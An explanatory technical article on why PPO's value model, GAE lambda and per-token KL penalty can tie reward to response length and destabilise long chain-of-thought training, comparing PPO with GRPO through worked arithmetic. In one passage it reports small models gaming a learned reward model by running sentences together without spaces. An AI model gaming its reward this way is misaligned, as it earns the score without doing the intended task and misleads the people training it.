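# Why PPO's value model and per-token KL penalty can tie reward to response length and destabilise long chain-of-thought training

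## How PPO turns one final score into a signal for every token

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that lets a model act, scores the outcome and makes the better actions more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI then applied it to language models, and it became the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that ChatGPT made widely known.

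Newer language models write a long chain of thought before they answer, a reasoning trace of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Standard PPO has had trouble training models to do this. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) reports that responses shrank soon after training began, and that accuracy on competition mathematics fell with them. The suspected causes are the value model, a network that predicts the final score from unfinished text, and the KL penalty, a small deduction at every token for drifting away from an earlier version of the model. Either can make the training signal depend on the length of a response, but they do so in different ways, as the arithmetic below shows.

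### Text as a sequence of decisions

Text generation can be described in terms of the states, actions and rewards that reinforcement learning needs. The state is the prefix, which is the prompt plus the response so far. The action is the choice of the next token from a fixed vocabulary. The transition is deterministic because the new state is the old prefix with the chosen token added to the end. The episode stops when the model produces an end marker, and only after that is the whole response given a single score.

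A language model that writes a 3,000-token proof makes 3,000 decisions but gets only one score, at the end. A simulated robot, by contrast, collects reward at every time step, for example for its forward speed. Working out which of the model's 3,000 decisions deserve credit for the score is called the credit assignment problem, and most of PPO's machinery exists to deal with it.

One can also avoid the problem by treating the whole response as a single action with a single reward. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that both views are in use, and that the choice between them determines whether every token gets its own signal or all tokens share one. PPO with a value model takes the token-level view, but it follows the whole-response view in not discounting the reward. Reinforcement learning normally discounts later rewards by a factor gamma per step, but language-model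 training sets gamma to 1 because the score applies to the response as a whole and there is no principled reason to give early tokens less of it.

### Four models

Standard PPO for language models keeps four networks at hand.

The policy is the language model being trained. Given a prefix, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and sampling from those probabilities produces the text. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model, usually from just before reinforcement learning began. It is used only to compute the probability it would have given to each token the policy samples.

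The final reward usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of pairs of responses to output a higher number for the response they preferred. For mathematics or code, the reward can instead come from a verifier, a rule-based checker that gives, for example, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The value model, or critic, takes a prefix and predicts the reward still to come if the current policy continues from there. For example, if the policy generates a hundred fresh continuations of a half-written solution and sixty end in the right answer, the prefix is worth about 0.6, ignoring the KL penalty. Averaging over sampled continuations like this gives a Monte Carlo value, but it takes a lot of compute. The value model instead estimates the value at every token in one pass. Its estimates are for a particular policy, so they go out of date as the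 policy improves.

The value model does not have to be as large as the policy. OpenAI's first instruction-following models, InstructGPT, had up to 175 billion parameters but were trained with a value model of 6 billion (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

### From one score to a reward at each token

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the response, $T$ for the number of tokens, and $s_t$ for the prefix just before token $t$. Let $\pi$ be the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy and $R$ the final reward. The reward at token $t$ is

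$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} R & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each token receives a penalty, scaled by the coefficient beta, that is proportional to how much more probable the token has become since the reference policy. The last token also receives the final reward. If a token has become less probable, its penalty is negative and acts as a small reward. Averaged over the tokens the policy might have chosen, the penalty equals beta times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models at that point, which is never negative. The penalties add up along the response, so a longer response tends to have a larger total penalty.

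*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used the KL penalty to keep the policy near the language model it started from. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts, gave two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one style of output, and it keeps the text within the range that the reward model saw in training. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) ran into the second problem when they reproduced the summarisation work in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. Two of their smallest models drifted unusually far from the reference model. Both earned higher total reward than the other runs, even with the penalty included, by running whole sentences together without spaces. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

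The KL coefficient, beta, was typically small. The summarisation work set it to 0.05 and InstructGPT to 0.02. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) also used 0.05, but lowered it to 0.0325 for its larger reward models. In one completion that Huang and colleagues logged, the last token receives a score of 4.50 and every other reward is a KL penalty. There is less reason to use the penalty with a verifier, because a verifier is harder to game than a reward model, and Lambert notes that many reasoning projects now switch it off.

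### TD errors and the sum that combines them

Most tokens now have a reward close to zero, which says little about whether they were good choices. The value model fills the gap. Its prediction before a token and its prediction after it give two estimates of the same response's prospects, and the change between them is evidence about the token. Temporal-difference error, or TD error, is the name for that change plus the token's own reward:

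$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $V$ is the value model's prediction, and is zero once the response has ended. If the policy writes a token and the predicted reward jumps from 0.4 to 0.9, the token looks like a good one. It may also be that the value model is wrong.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed a way to hedge. What the policy needs is an advantage for each token, an estimate of how much better the token was than the policy's average choice at that point. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) computes it by adding the later TD errors to the present one, with weights that shrink by a factor lambda at each step:

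$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots + \lambda^{T-t}\,\delta_T .$$

At lambda = 0 only the token's own TD error counts. At lambda = 1 every later TD error counts in full.

A four-token response illustrates the difference. The prompt asks for 6 times 7, and the response is "It", "is", "42" and the end marker. A verifier gives the response a reward of 1, and the KL penalty coefficient, beta, is 0.05. The log-ratios and the value model's predictions are invented.

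| Token | Log-ratio | Reward | Prediction before the token | TD error | Advantage, lambda = 0.95 | Advantage, lambda = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.4 | −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.401 | 0.45 |
| is | −0.2 | 0.01 | 0.60 | −0.19 | 0.338 | 0.37 |
| 42 | 0.6 | −0.03 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.556 | 0.56 |
| end marker | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.090 | 0.09 |

The first TD error is −0.02 + 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.08. The last is 0.99 + 0 − 0.90 = 0.09, where the next value is 0 because nothing follows the end marker. The advantages are easiest to compute backwards. At lambda = 0.95, the advantage is 0.09 for the end marker, 0.47 + 0.95 × 0.09 = 0.556 for "42", −0.19 + 0.95 × 0.556 = 0.338 for "is", and 0.08 + 0.95 × 0.338 = 0.401 for "It".

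At lambda = 1 there is a shortcut. Write out the sum for "It" and each intermediate prediction appears twice, once with a plus sign as the "after" of one token and once with a minus sign as the "before" of the next. The 0.60, the 0.40 and the 0.90 all cancel. What remains is

$$\hat{A}_t = (r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T) - V(s_t),$$

the rewards actually received from this token on, minus the value predicted before it. For "It" that is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, as in the table. The sum telescopes, as mathematicians say, and Schulman and colleagues give this as a special case of their formula.

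The surviving prediction is harmless on average, because the value model makes it before the policy draws the token. Subtracting a fixed number $b$ from the score of every candidate token changes the expected update by $b$ times

$$\sum_v \pi(v \mid s_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(v \mid s_t) = \nabla \sum_v \pi(v \mid s_t) = \nabla 1 = 0,$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the direction in which the policy's parameters would move and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The pushes cancel because probabilities always sum to one. So at lambda = 1 the value model is only a baseline. A good baseline makes the signal less noisy and a bad one makes it noisier, but an error in the baseline does not tilt the expected update towards the wrong tokens.

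Below 1 the cancellation is incomplete. Collecting terms gives

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l r_{t+l} \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{l-1} V(s_{t+l}) \;-\; V(s_t).$$

The new middle term adds predictions about later prefixes to the policy's signal, and those predictions depend on the token the policy has just chosen. Suppose the value model wrongly predicts 0.40 instead of 0.90 for the prefix that ends in "42". At lambda = 1 the advantage of "It" stays at exactly 0.45, but at lambda = 0.95 it falls from 0.401 to 0.378, even though the response and its reward are the same as before.

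The final reward reaches the first token of a $T$-token response with weight $\lambda^{T-1}$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, that weight is 0.86 for the four-token response, about 0.09 for one of 48 tokens, and less than $10^{-22}$ for one of 1,000. The value model's predictions carry the rest of the weight, and in the 1,000-token response the next hundred predictions carry more than 99% of it. The first token's training signal in a long response therefore depends almost entirely on what the value model predicted over the next few sentences, and very little of it comes directly from whether the answer was right.

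A low lambda can still be reasonable in principle, because it reduces noise. At lambda = 1, each token's estimate includes all the randomness of the text that follows it. Schulman and colleagues state that a lambda below 1 adds bias only if the value model is inaccurate. They also considered bias worse than noise, since more samples will average out noise, while a biased estimate can lead training to a poor solution however much data it has.

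### What the two trained networks minimise and maximise

In each round of training, the policy generates a batch of responses. The reward model scores them, the reference model supplies its token probabilities, and the value model supplies its predictions. The formulas above turn these into advantages. Training then updates the policy and the value model, while the other two models stay fixed.

The value model learns by squared error:

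$$L_V = \left(V(s_t) - \hat{V}_t\right)^2 .$$

The target $\hat{V}_t$ can be the sum of rewards received from token $t$ onward. Many implementations instead use the advantage plus the old prediction, so lambda also affects what the value model is trained to predict. In the example, the target for the prefix before "It" is 0.95 at lambda = 1. At lambda = 0.95 it is 0.401 + 0.50 = 0.901, part of which is the value model's own earlier output. Both kinds of target include the KL penalties, so the value model has to predict future drift from the reference model as well as future success.

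The policy maximises PPO's clipped objective, averaged over tokens:

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)} .$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch, and the clip function limits the ratio to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token had probability 0.10 under the old policy. If its advantage is positive, the objective increases as the probability rises to 0.12, then stays flat. If its advantage is negative, the objective increases as the probability falls to 0.08, then stays flat. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the objective uses the unclipped ratio, so the full gradient remains to correct it. Clipping is meant to allow several gradient steps on one batch without moving the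 policy far from the one that generated the data. Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, while leaving the policy change unrestrained averaged −0.39.

The same paper tested a KL penalty as an alternative to clipping, which scored somewhat worse, at 0.74 with its best setting. That penalty measured distance from the previous round's policy and limited the size of a single update, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF measures distance from a frozen reference and accumulates over the whole of training.

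### Where two defaults came from

Researchers applied PPO to long reasoning with two settings that nobody had chosen for that task: lambda = 0.95 and a value model initialised from the reward model.

The lambda value of 0.95 came from experiments with simulated robots and games. In 2015, Schulman and colleagues trained simulated bodies to walk and stand up, and got the best results in most tasks with lambda between 0.9 and 0.99. The best range for a two-legged walker was 0.96 to 0.99. For standing up, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well. The 2017 PPO experiments used 0.95 for both the robots and the Atari games. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used the same value for language models in 2020, and Huang and colleagues kept it in 2024.

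A low lambda suited the robot tasks better than it suits text. A walking robot earned a reward for its speed every hundredth of a second, so an episode's rewards added up to a noisy total. The effects of each step also mostly showed up soon after it. GAE gives little weight to effects more than about 1/(1 − lambda) steps away, or slightly fewer when gamma is below 1. At a lambda of 0.95 that is about 20 steps, which is a fraction of a second for the robot and about a sentence for a language model. Yuan and colleagues compare the two settings and argue that a response with one bounded score at its end has no accumulating reward noise to reduce, at least when training the value model.

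The walking reward in the 2015 paper also included a constant bonus for each time step. Without it, the robot might have learned to end the episode as quickly as possible to avoid the small penalties at every step.

The second default, starting the value model from the reward model, seemed sensible because both read text and output a number, and a network that already recognises good summaries should have a head start in predicting their scores. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* did this in 2020, and InstructGPT followed in 2022. InstructGPT's reward model was sized partly with this in mind, since reward models of 175 billion parameters trained unstably and so made poor starting points for a value model. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, kept the practice even after verifiers had replaced the reward model for scoring. The textbook *Foundations of Large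 Language Models* (2025) mentions an alternative, which is to start both the reward model and the value model from a pre-trained language model.

But a reward model is trained to score a response only at the end marker, while a value model has to predict that score from every token. Training doesn't constrain the reward model's outputs at earlier tokens, and Huang and colleagues found that these were almost always negative. In their example, the first tokens of a summary get −4.87, −4.47 and −5.85, the second-to-last gets 0.24, and the end marker gets 0.65. A value model copied from that network therefore starts training by predicting low scores for unfinished responses. A correct value model would have predicted roughly the summary's final, positive score from early on.

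Neither default did enough damage to stop PPO from working on summaries of under 48 tokens or on InstructGPT's responses of at most about a thousand tokens. Huang and colleagues considered it helpful to initialise the value model from the reward model, citing earlier work in which this improved the first policy updates.

### A baseline without a value model

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work and later used for its reasoning model R1, drops the value model. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses with final rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and the advantage of response $i$ is

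$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)} .$$

If two of four responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so every token in a correct response gets an advantage of +1 and every token in an incorrect one gets −1. GRPO also normally adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward before computing advantages.

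At lambda = 1, PPO and GRPO both subtract a baseline from the reward actually received, apart from differences in scaling and the KL term. GRPO's baseline depends only on the prompt, while PPO's can change from token to token, so a token that comes after the decisive step can get a smaller share of the credit. This is useful only if the value model's predictions are good. Lambert says GRPO has two benefits. It avoids training a value model from a language model, which researchers have no settled way to do, and it saves memory because there is one fewer large network to store.

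### What a long chain of thought looks like

Answers from current reasoning models can run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens, by Lambert's figures. The extra length is not just more of the same prose. The model proposes something, checks it, and sometimes takes it back. Here is an invented miniature, for the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6:

> There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, so the answer is 41. Wait, 12 is on both lists, so I've counted some numbers twice. There are 8 multiples of 12 up to 100. That gives 41 − 8 = 33.

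The verifier gives the final answer, 33, a reward of 1. The value model must assign a value to every prefix, including the one that ends at "so the answer is 41". That prefix is mathematically wrong, but its correct value is the probability that this policy will go on to correct the overlap error. For the same prefix, that probability might be 0.1 for a policy that rarely checks its work and 0.9 for one that nearly always does. DeepSeek's objection to value models starts from this kind of text, which is a weak guide to the final reward because the policy may still revise it.

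## DeepSeek's argument: early text that is later revised says little about the final reward

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO, which does not use a value model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at first said this choice saved compute, since a value model is typically as large as the policy. A later version of the paper adds a second reason in an appendix comparing GRPO with PPO. The value model has to predict the final reward from a partial response, which they call "inherently difficult" when the only reward comes at the end. They think prediction gets harder as responses grow, because the policy then reflects and revises more. If the policy may later contradict its early text, that text is a poor guide to how the response will end. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version that *Nature* published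 in September 2025, repeats the argument.

DeepSeek saw this kind of revision in its training runs. R1-Zero, a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, went from writing hundreds of tokens per response to thousands, and it began to re-examine its work without having been shown examples of this. In one response, it squares an equation twice, reaches a fourth-degree polynomial, writes "Wait, wait" and goes back to the beginning.

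The appendix states the argument in a few sentences and without mathematics. Some invented numbers help to show how much of it is right.

### What revision does to the true value

Suppose a policy gets a certain step right half the time. After a correct step, it solves the problem with probability 0.90. After an error, if it never revises anything, that probability is 0.05, so the values of the correct and incorrect prefixes differ by 0.85.

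Now suppose that the policy catches 80% of its errors, and that an error it has caught does no lasting harm, so that it then succeeds with probability 0.90 as before. The value just after an error becomes

$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.73,$$

and the gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.17. In general, if the policy catches a share $c$ of its errors, the gap is $(1-c) \times 0.85$.

| Share of errors caught | Value after an error | Gap to a correct step | Sampled outcomes needed, relative to no revision |
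|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.475 | 0.425 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.73 | 0.17 | 25 |
| 95% | 0.8575 | 0.0425 | 400 |

The last column matters because nobody gives the value model these probabilities. It has to learn them from sampled outcomes, each a 0 or a 1, and the number of samples needed to tell two averages apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. A gap one fifth as large takes 25 times as many samples if the noise stays the same. But outcomes after an error also become noisier, since a success rate of 0.73 is closer to a coin flip than one of 0.05 is, and this raises the factor to about 52.

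Longer responses make the gap smaller if they contain more checks. If each check independently catches the error with probability 0.3, the gap is about 0.60 with one check, 0.14 with five, and 0.02 with ten.

The value model's task is still possible when responses revise earlier text, because it has to predict the average reward from a prefix, not whether a particular response will succeed. That average is well defined in both cases: after the error, it is 0.73 with revision and 0.05 without. Revision also makes early predictions easier in one respect. A value model that ignored the step and predicted the midpoint for both prefixes would be off by only 0.085 with revision, where the midpoint is 0.815, compared with 0.425 without.

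Revision reduces how much the early text reveals about the final reward. Whether the step was correct accounts for 72% of the variance in the final reward without revision, but only 5% when 80% of errors are caught. So DeepSeek's claim holds for the final reward of a single response. With revision, training does little to teach the value model the difference between the two prefixes, because ignoring it adds little to the squared error. The policy still needs that difference to learn to avoid the error. If the value model's prediction for one prefix were off by 0.2, it could rank the two prefixes in the wrong order with revision, but not without it.

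### The value jumps where the policy notices the error

A separate claim is that the true value varies less in the early part of the response, then changes sharply at the point where the policy either notices its error or fails to.

In the example about multiples of 4 and 6, the policy wrote "so the answer is 41" and then "Wait, 12 is on both lists". With the numbers above, the second remark raises the value from 0.73 to 0.90. If the policy instead misses its last chance to check, the value drops from 0.73 to 0.05. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel (0.8 × 0.17 = 0.2 × 0.68), as they must if 0.73 was the right value beforehand. Together they account for about eight times as much of the variance in the final reward as the original step does, so most of the information about the reward comes later in the text.

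A perfect value model's predictions would therefore stay fairly flat over the early part of such a response and change abruptly later. Flat early predictions are expected, but predictions that stay flat while the policy corrects a fatal error are evidence of a fault, which researchers have since measured directly. The predicted reward should jump when the policy corrects an error, and the correction is visible in the text. A drop is harder to detect because the policy carries on without mentioning the error, so the value model has to recognise it unaided.

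This also makes lambda important. If the policy corrects an error a thousand tokens after making it, the jump at the correction has almost no weight in the erroneous token's advantage when lambda is 0.95. That advantage then depends on predictions made soon after the error, where the true values differ by only 0.17.

### How often policies recover

All of this depends on how many errors the policy catches, and 80% seems high for the smaller open models used in the relevant experiments.

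In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) came close to measuring the gap itself. They took the closing summaries of correct responses to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and removed the sentences that gave the answer away. They put each summary at the start of a new chain of thought, followed by the word "Alternatively", and let the model continue. In a second version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it remained in the summary. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on R1's outputs, reached the right answer 94.8% of the time with the first version and 28.5% with the second. Qwen3-8B did so 71.4% and 37.0% of the time.

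These gaps are 66 and 34 percentage points, well above the 17 in the example. If we assume that a model never got the right answer when it missed the altered number, the two models recovered in roughly 30% and 52% of the cases where they could have. A planted error differs slightly from a model's own because it puts a number that doesn't fit into a sound derivation, but the models' own errors had a similar effect. When the first stretch of reasoning pointed to a wrong answer, the 7B model's final accuracy fell by 40% on average. It fell by at least 33% on easy and hard problems alike, so the drop isn't only due to hard problems going wrong at every stage.

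Other evidence that models rarely correct themselves is weaker than it looks. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models do after their first complete answer. More than 90% of the later reflections kept the same answer, whether right or wrong, and continuing past the first answer raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. But a correct first answer leaves nothing to correct, and the count omits errors that the models caught before their first answer, which DeepSeek's argument also covers.

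Studies of failed responses have a similar problem. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 484 wrong responses from four models and found that in 89% of them the model committed itself to a mistaken assumption or approach and never revised it. This is weaker evidence against frequent revision than it seems, because the sample excludes responses that revision rescued. Even the invented policy that catches 80% of its errors would largely show the same pattern. Of every 100 of its responses that contain the error, 27 fail, and in 19 of those 27 the policy never caught it.

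Chen and colleagues cut failed responses at places where the model was already questioning its mistake, then sampled new continuations. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, 6.7% of these reached the right answer, compared with 17.5% when they cut just before the mistake. The problems were hard, so even continuations from before the mistake seldom succeeded. Still, the result suggests that an error the model fails to fix at one check tends to remain after the next, and that the gap in success rates does not shrink with length nearly as fast as it would if every check were independent.

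### Where the errors fall, and what a reader of the prefix could know

The position of an error matters for both sides of the argument. When an error comes early in a response, the policy has more text left in which to correct it. If the policy doesn't correct it, the value model also has more text in which to detect that the response is failing.

The findings seem at first to conflict about where errors begin. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to label each paragraph of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning as valid or invalid. In failed responses, over 85% of the switches from valid to invalid came in the first 30% of the text. Chen and colleagues found that 44.4% of the wrong commitments came in the first fifth. But in *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that more than 60% of first errors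 came after the 50th step.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from using different units. Zhu and colleagues measure an error's position as a share of the response, while Yang and colleagues count steps, so an error at step 80 of a 300-step response is both past the 50th step and within the first 30%. Zhu and colleagues also found that failed responses continue long after the error, with coherent paragraphs that build on a false premise, which makes the error look earlier as a share of the response. A failed response therefore often opens with dozens of sound steps, where the value model has no error to detect, followed by a long stretch in which the response is already likely to fail.

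The early text does contain usable information. Chen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to flag responses with a wrong commitment. Using only the first 20% of the text, it rated a flawed response as more likely to be flawed than a sound one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its training was much easier than a value model's, because its labels came from a judge that had access to the right answers and marked the location of the mistake. A value model usually learns from one final reward per response.

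The clues in the text can also be misleading. In *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests whether models can infer the best explanation from evidence, failing chains of thought had more unresolved contradictions from the first steps onward and more backtracking around the middle. Noticing an error improves that response's chance of success, but responses that backtrack a lot tend to be the ones in difficulty, so a value model that raised its estimate whenever "wait" appeared would often be wrong.

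*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty of predicting the final reward to the usual design, in which the value model must produce its estimate in a single pass. It reports better estimates from a value model that reasons in words first. This makes it hard to argue that the prediction is inherently infeasible, although it may well be infeasible for a value model that uses little compute and is trained only on final rewards.

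### Kimi k1.5's different objection

Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from January 2025, also had no value network. In *Kimi k1.5*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) give two reasons. One is training efficiency, which DeepSeek also cites. The other would apply even if a value network's predictions were perfect.

Du and colleagues imagine a model choosing between two reasoning steps, one that leads straight to the answer and one that contains an error. A perfect value function would give the erroneous step a lower value, so training would discourage it. They consider this undesirable, because a policy learns trial and error by making mistakes and recovering from them. If the only signal is whether the final answer is right, a response that recovers from an error gets credit for every step, including the error.

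I find no fault with that description of a single response, but on average the difference disappears.

Of 100 responses that make the error in the earlier example, 73 succeed and 27 fail. With the average success rate of 0.815 as the baseline, each success gets 1 − 0.815 = +0.185 and each failure gets −0.815. The total is −8.5, or −0.085 per response. A perfect value function gives the erroneous step 0.73 − 0.815, which is also −0.085. Leaving aside clipping and rescaling, a reward for the final answer alone therefore discourages the error as much on average as a perfect value function does, but with more noise.

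The perfect value function would also give the words that catch the error their own advantage of +0.17, so the policy could learn to recover from errors without being encouraged to make them. The objection still partly holds if the noise itself is useful, for instance because a few lucky recoveries early in training keep the policy exploring. But a benefit to exploration is no reason to think that values are hard to predict.

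### DeepSeek's comparison of PPO and GRPO

In an experiment also reported in DeepSeek's appendix, Guo and colleagues used PPO and GRPO to train DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. The model has 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for any one token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with lambda at the usual 0.95. Raising lambda to 1 improved PPO substantially and brought it close to GRPO.

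PPO came close to GRPO only at lambda = 1. Poor value predictions would produce this result, since they bias the policy's training signal only when lambda is below 1. That PPO did not surpass GRPO even at lambda = 1 is also weak evidence against the value model, because a good baseline for each token should have reduced the noise more than a group average can.

But the experiment shows that PPO is sensitive to lambda, not that revision makes the final reward unpredictable. It didn't measure the value model's accuracy or relate PPO's performance to the length of the responses or how often the policy revised them. If revision were the cause, PPO's disadvantage at a lambda of 0.95 should grow as revision becomes more common, which can't be tested with a single model on a single task.

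DeepSeek's practical case for GRPO does not need the revision argument. Guo and colleagues accept that a well-tuned PPO can perform comparably, but the tuning takes extra training runs, and the value model takes memory and computation throughout. For a company training a very large model, that may be reason enough. (Their remark in the same appendix that PPO's KL penalty may hold down response length is a separate point, which has nothing to do with predicting the reward.)

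Another, more ordinary explanation for the poor result at 0.95 is that a value model copied from a reward model makes low early predictions, which would do damage at that setting even if no response ever revised a step.

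## ByteDance's experiments: responses collapse in length with no KL penalty at all

In March 2025, Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance tested the more ordinary explanation. They blamed PPO's collapse on two faults in how it trains and uses the value model, and fixed both in a version called value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). A month later, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both fixes, added five other changes, and then removed each of the seven one at a time. The fixes worked in both papers, but the first paper's explanation of why they work needs correcting. Most of the error it describes cancels out on average, and a related error causes the damage.

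### A collapse without a KL penalty

Yuan and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, and fine-tuned it on a few dozen examples that put the reasoning between special markers before the answer. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems from past AIME competitions and some difficult artificial ones. A verifier checked only the answer, giving +1 if it was correct and −1 if it was incorrect, so the reward did not depend on the length of the reasoning. They kept two usual PPO settings, a lambda of 0.95 and a value model initialised from a reward model.

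ByteDance set the KL coefficient, beta, to 0 because it did not expect the policy to game a verifier. Every token before the last therefore had a reward of zero. Responses still became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy on AIME ended at 5.6%. A KL penalty can't have caused this collapse, though it may well cause similar ones elsewhere.

Yue and colleagues saw the same collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-32B without the initial fine-tuning. Plain PPO reached 5%, and the model ended up answering directly, without reasoning. Their paper doesn't report a KL coefficient, so VC-PPO is better evidence that the collapse can happen with no KL penalty.

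The scores in both papers are useful only for comparing runs within one setup. By July 2026, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 97.3% on AIME 2025 for a 30-billion-parameter model that could run Python.

### How low scores for unfinished text reward stopping

A value model copied from a reward model at first scores unfinished text low, so its predicted reward rises as the text nears its end. Each rise is a positive TD error, which raises the advantages of the token where it occurs and the tokens before it. Yuan and colleagues plotted advantages against position and found that earlier tokens had more positive advantages. They concluded that training favours early tokens and so shortens responses.

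That last step doesn't follow, because a policy cannot choose early tokens over late ones. It has to choose some token at every position, and the probabilities at each position sum to one. If every candidate for the tenth token gets the same erroneous bonus, the resulting updates cancel on average, as they do for any baseline. The value model's errors can shorten responses only if they favour some candidates for a position over others.

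It is also doubtful that the bias accumulates along the response. At a lambda of 0.95, a token's advantage covers roughly the next 20 tokens, so it includes no more of the rise in the value model's predictions when 5,000 tokens follow than when 500 do. Advantages can be highest at the start only if the predictions rise fastest there.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li²SAO*, a study from the Chinese retailer JD.com, give the algebra that locates the harm. Let $e_t$ be the value model's error at prefix $s_t$, meaning its prediction minus the true value. Compared with a perfect value model, the advantage of token $t$ changes by

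$$-e_t + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l \ge 1} \lambda^{l-1} e_{t+l},$$

where the sum runs over the later unfinished prefixes. The first term is part of the baseline and cancels on average. The second depends on the text that follows, which means it can favour one candidate over another. At lambda = 1 it vanishes.

Suppose the policy is in the middle of a solution and can write either "Wait", followed by another 1,000 tokens of reasoning, or "So the answer is", followed by 20 tokens. It succeeds half the time either way, so with rewards of +1 and −1 the true value of both options is 0. The value model predicts −0.8 whenever the policy is still reasoning, and correctly predicts 0 once the policy is stating its answer.

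| Next words | Change from the current error | Change from later errors, lambda = 0.95 | Total, lambda = 0.95 | Total, lambda = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| "So the answer is" | +0.8 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

At lambda = 1, stopping and continuing get the same bonus, so training favours neither. At lambda = 0.95, stopping gets 0.8 more, which is as much credit as a token should get for raising the chance of success from 50% to 90%. The policy therefore learns to write whatever makes the text look nearly finished.

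Even a value model that was too low by the same 0.8 on every unfinished prefix would reward stopping, though less. The underestimate ends when the response does, so the advantage is too high by $0.8 \times 0.95^{20}$, about 0.29, with 20 tokens left, and by almost nothing with 1,000 tokens left.

The real errors may have been much larger than 0.8. Yue and colleagues say reward models give scores from about −4 to 4, and in the summarisation example from Huang and colleagues, the first tokens scored nearly −5. A verifier's reward of only +1 or −1 can't outweigh errors of that size.

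Yuan and colleagues' explanation can still partly hold, because the cancellation assumes that every token has the same weight in the loss. Yue and colleagues' plain PPO averaged the loss within each response and then across responses, so each token's weight was one divided by its response's length. If one candidate leads to a 500-token response and another to a 5,000-token response, the same undeserved bonus pushes the first up ten times as hard. Bai and colleagues point out that such weights break the usual cancellation, because a response's length depends on tokens the policy has yet to choose. A bonus for early tokens would then favour short responses. Yuan and colleagues do not say how they averaged the loss.

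An experiment that kept the badly initialised value model, weighted all tokens equally, and set lambda to 1 for the policy would help to separate these explanations. If the harm comes through the later predictions, responses should keep their length. Neither ByteDance paper reports such a run. DeepSeek's finding that PPO recovered at lambda = 1 is consistent with harm through the later predictions, but DeepSeek did not report response lengths for that test.

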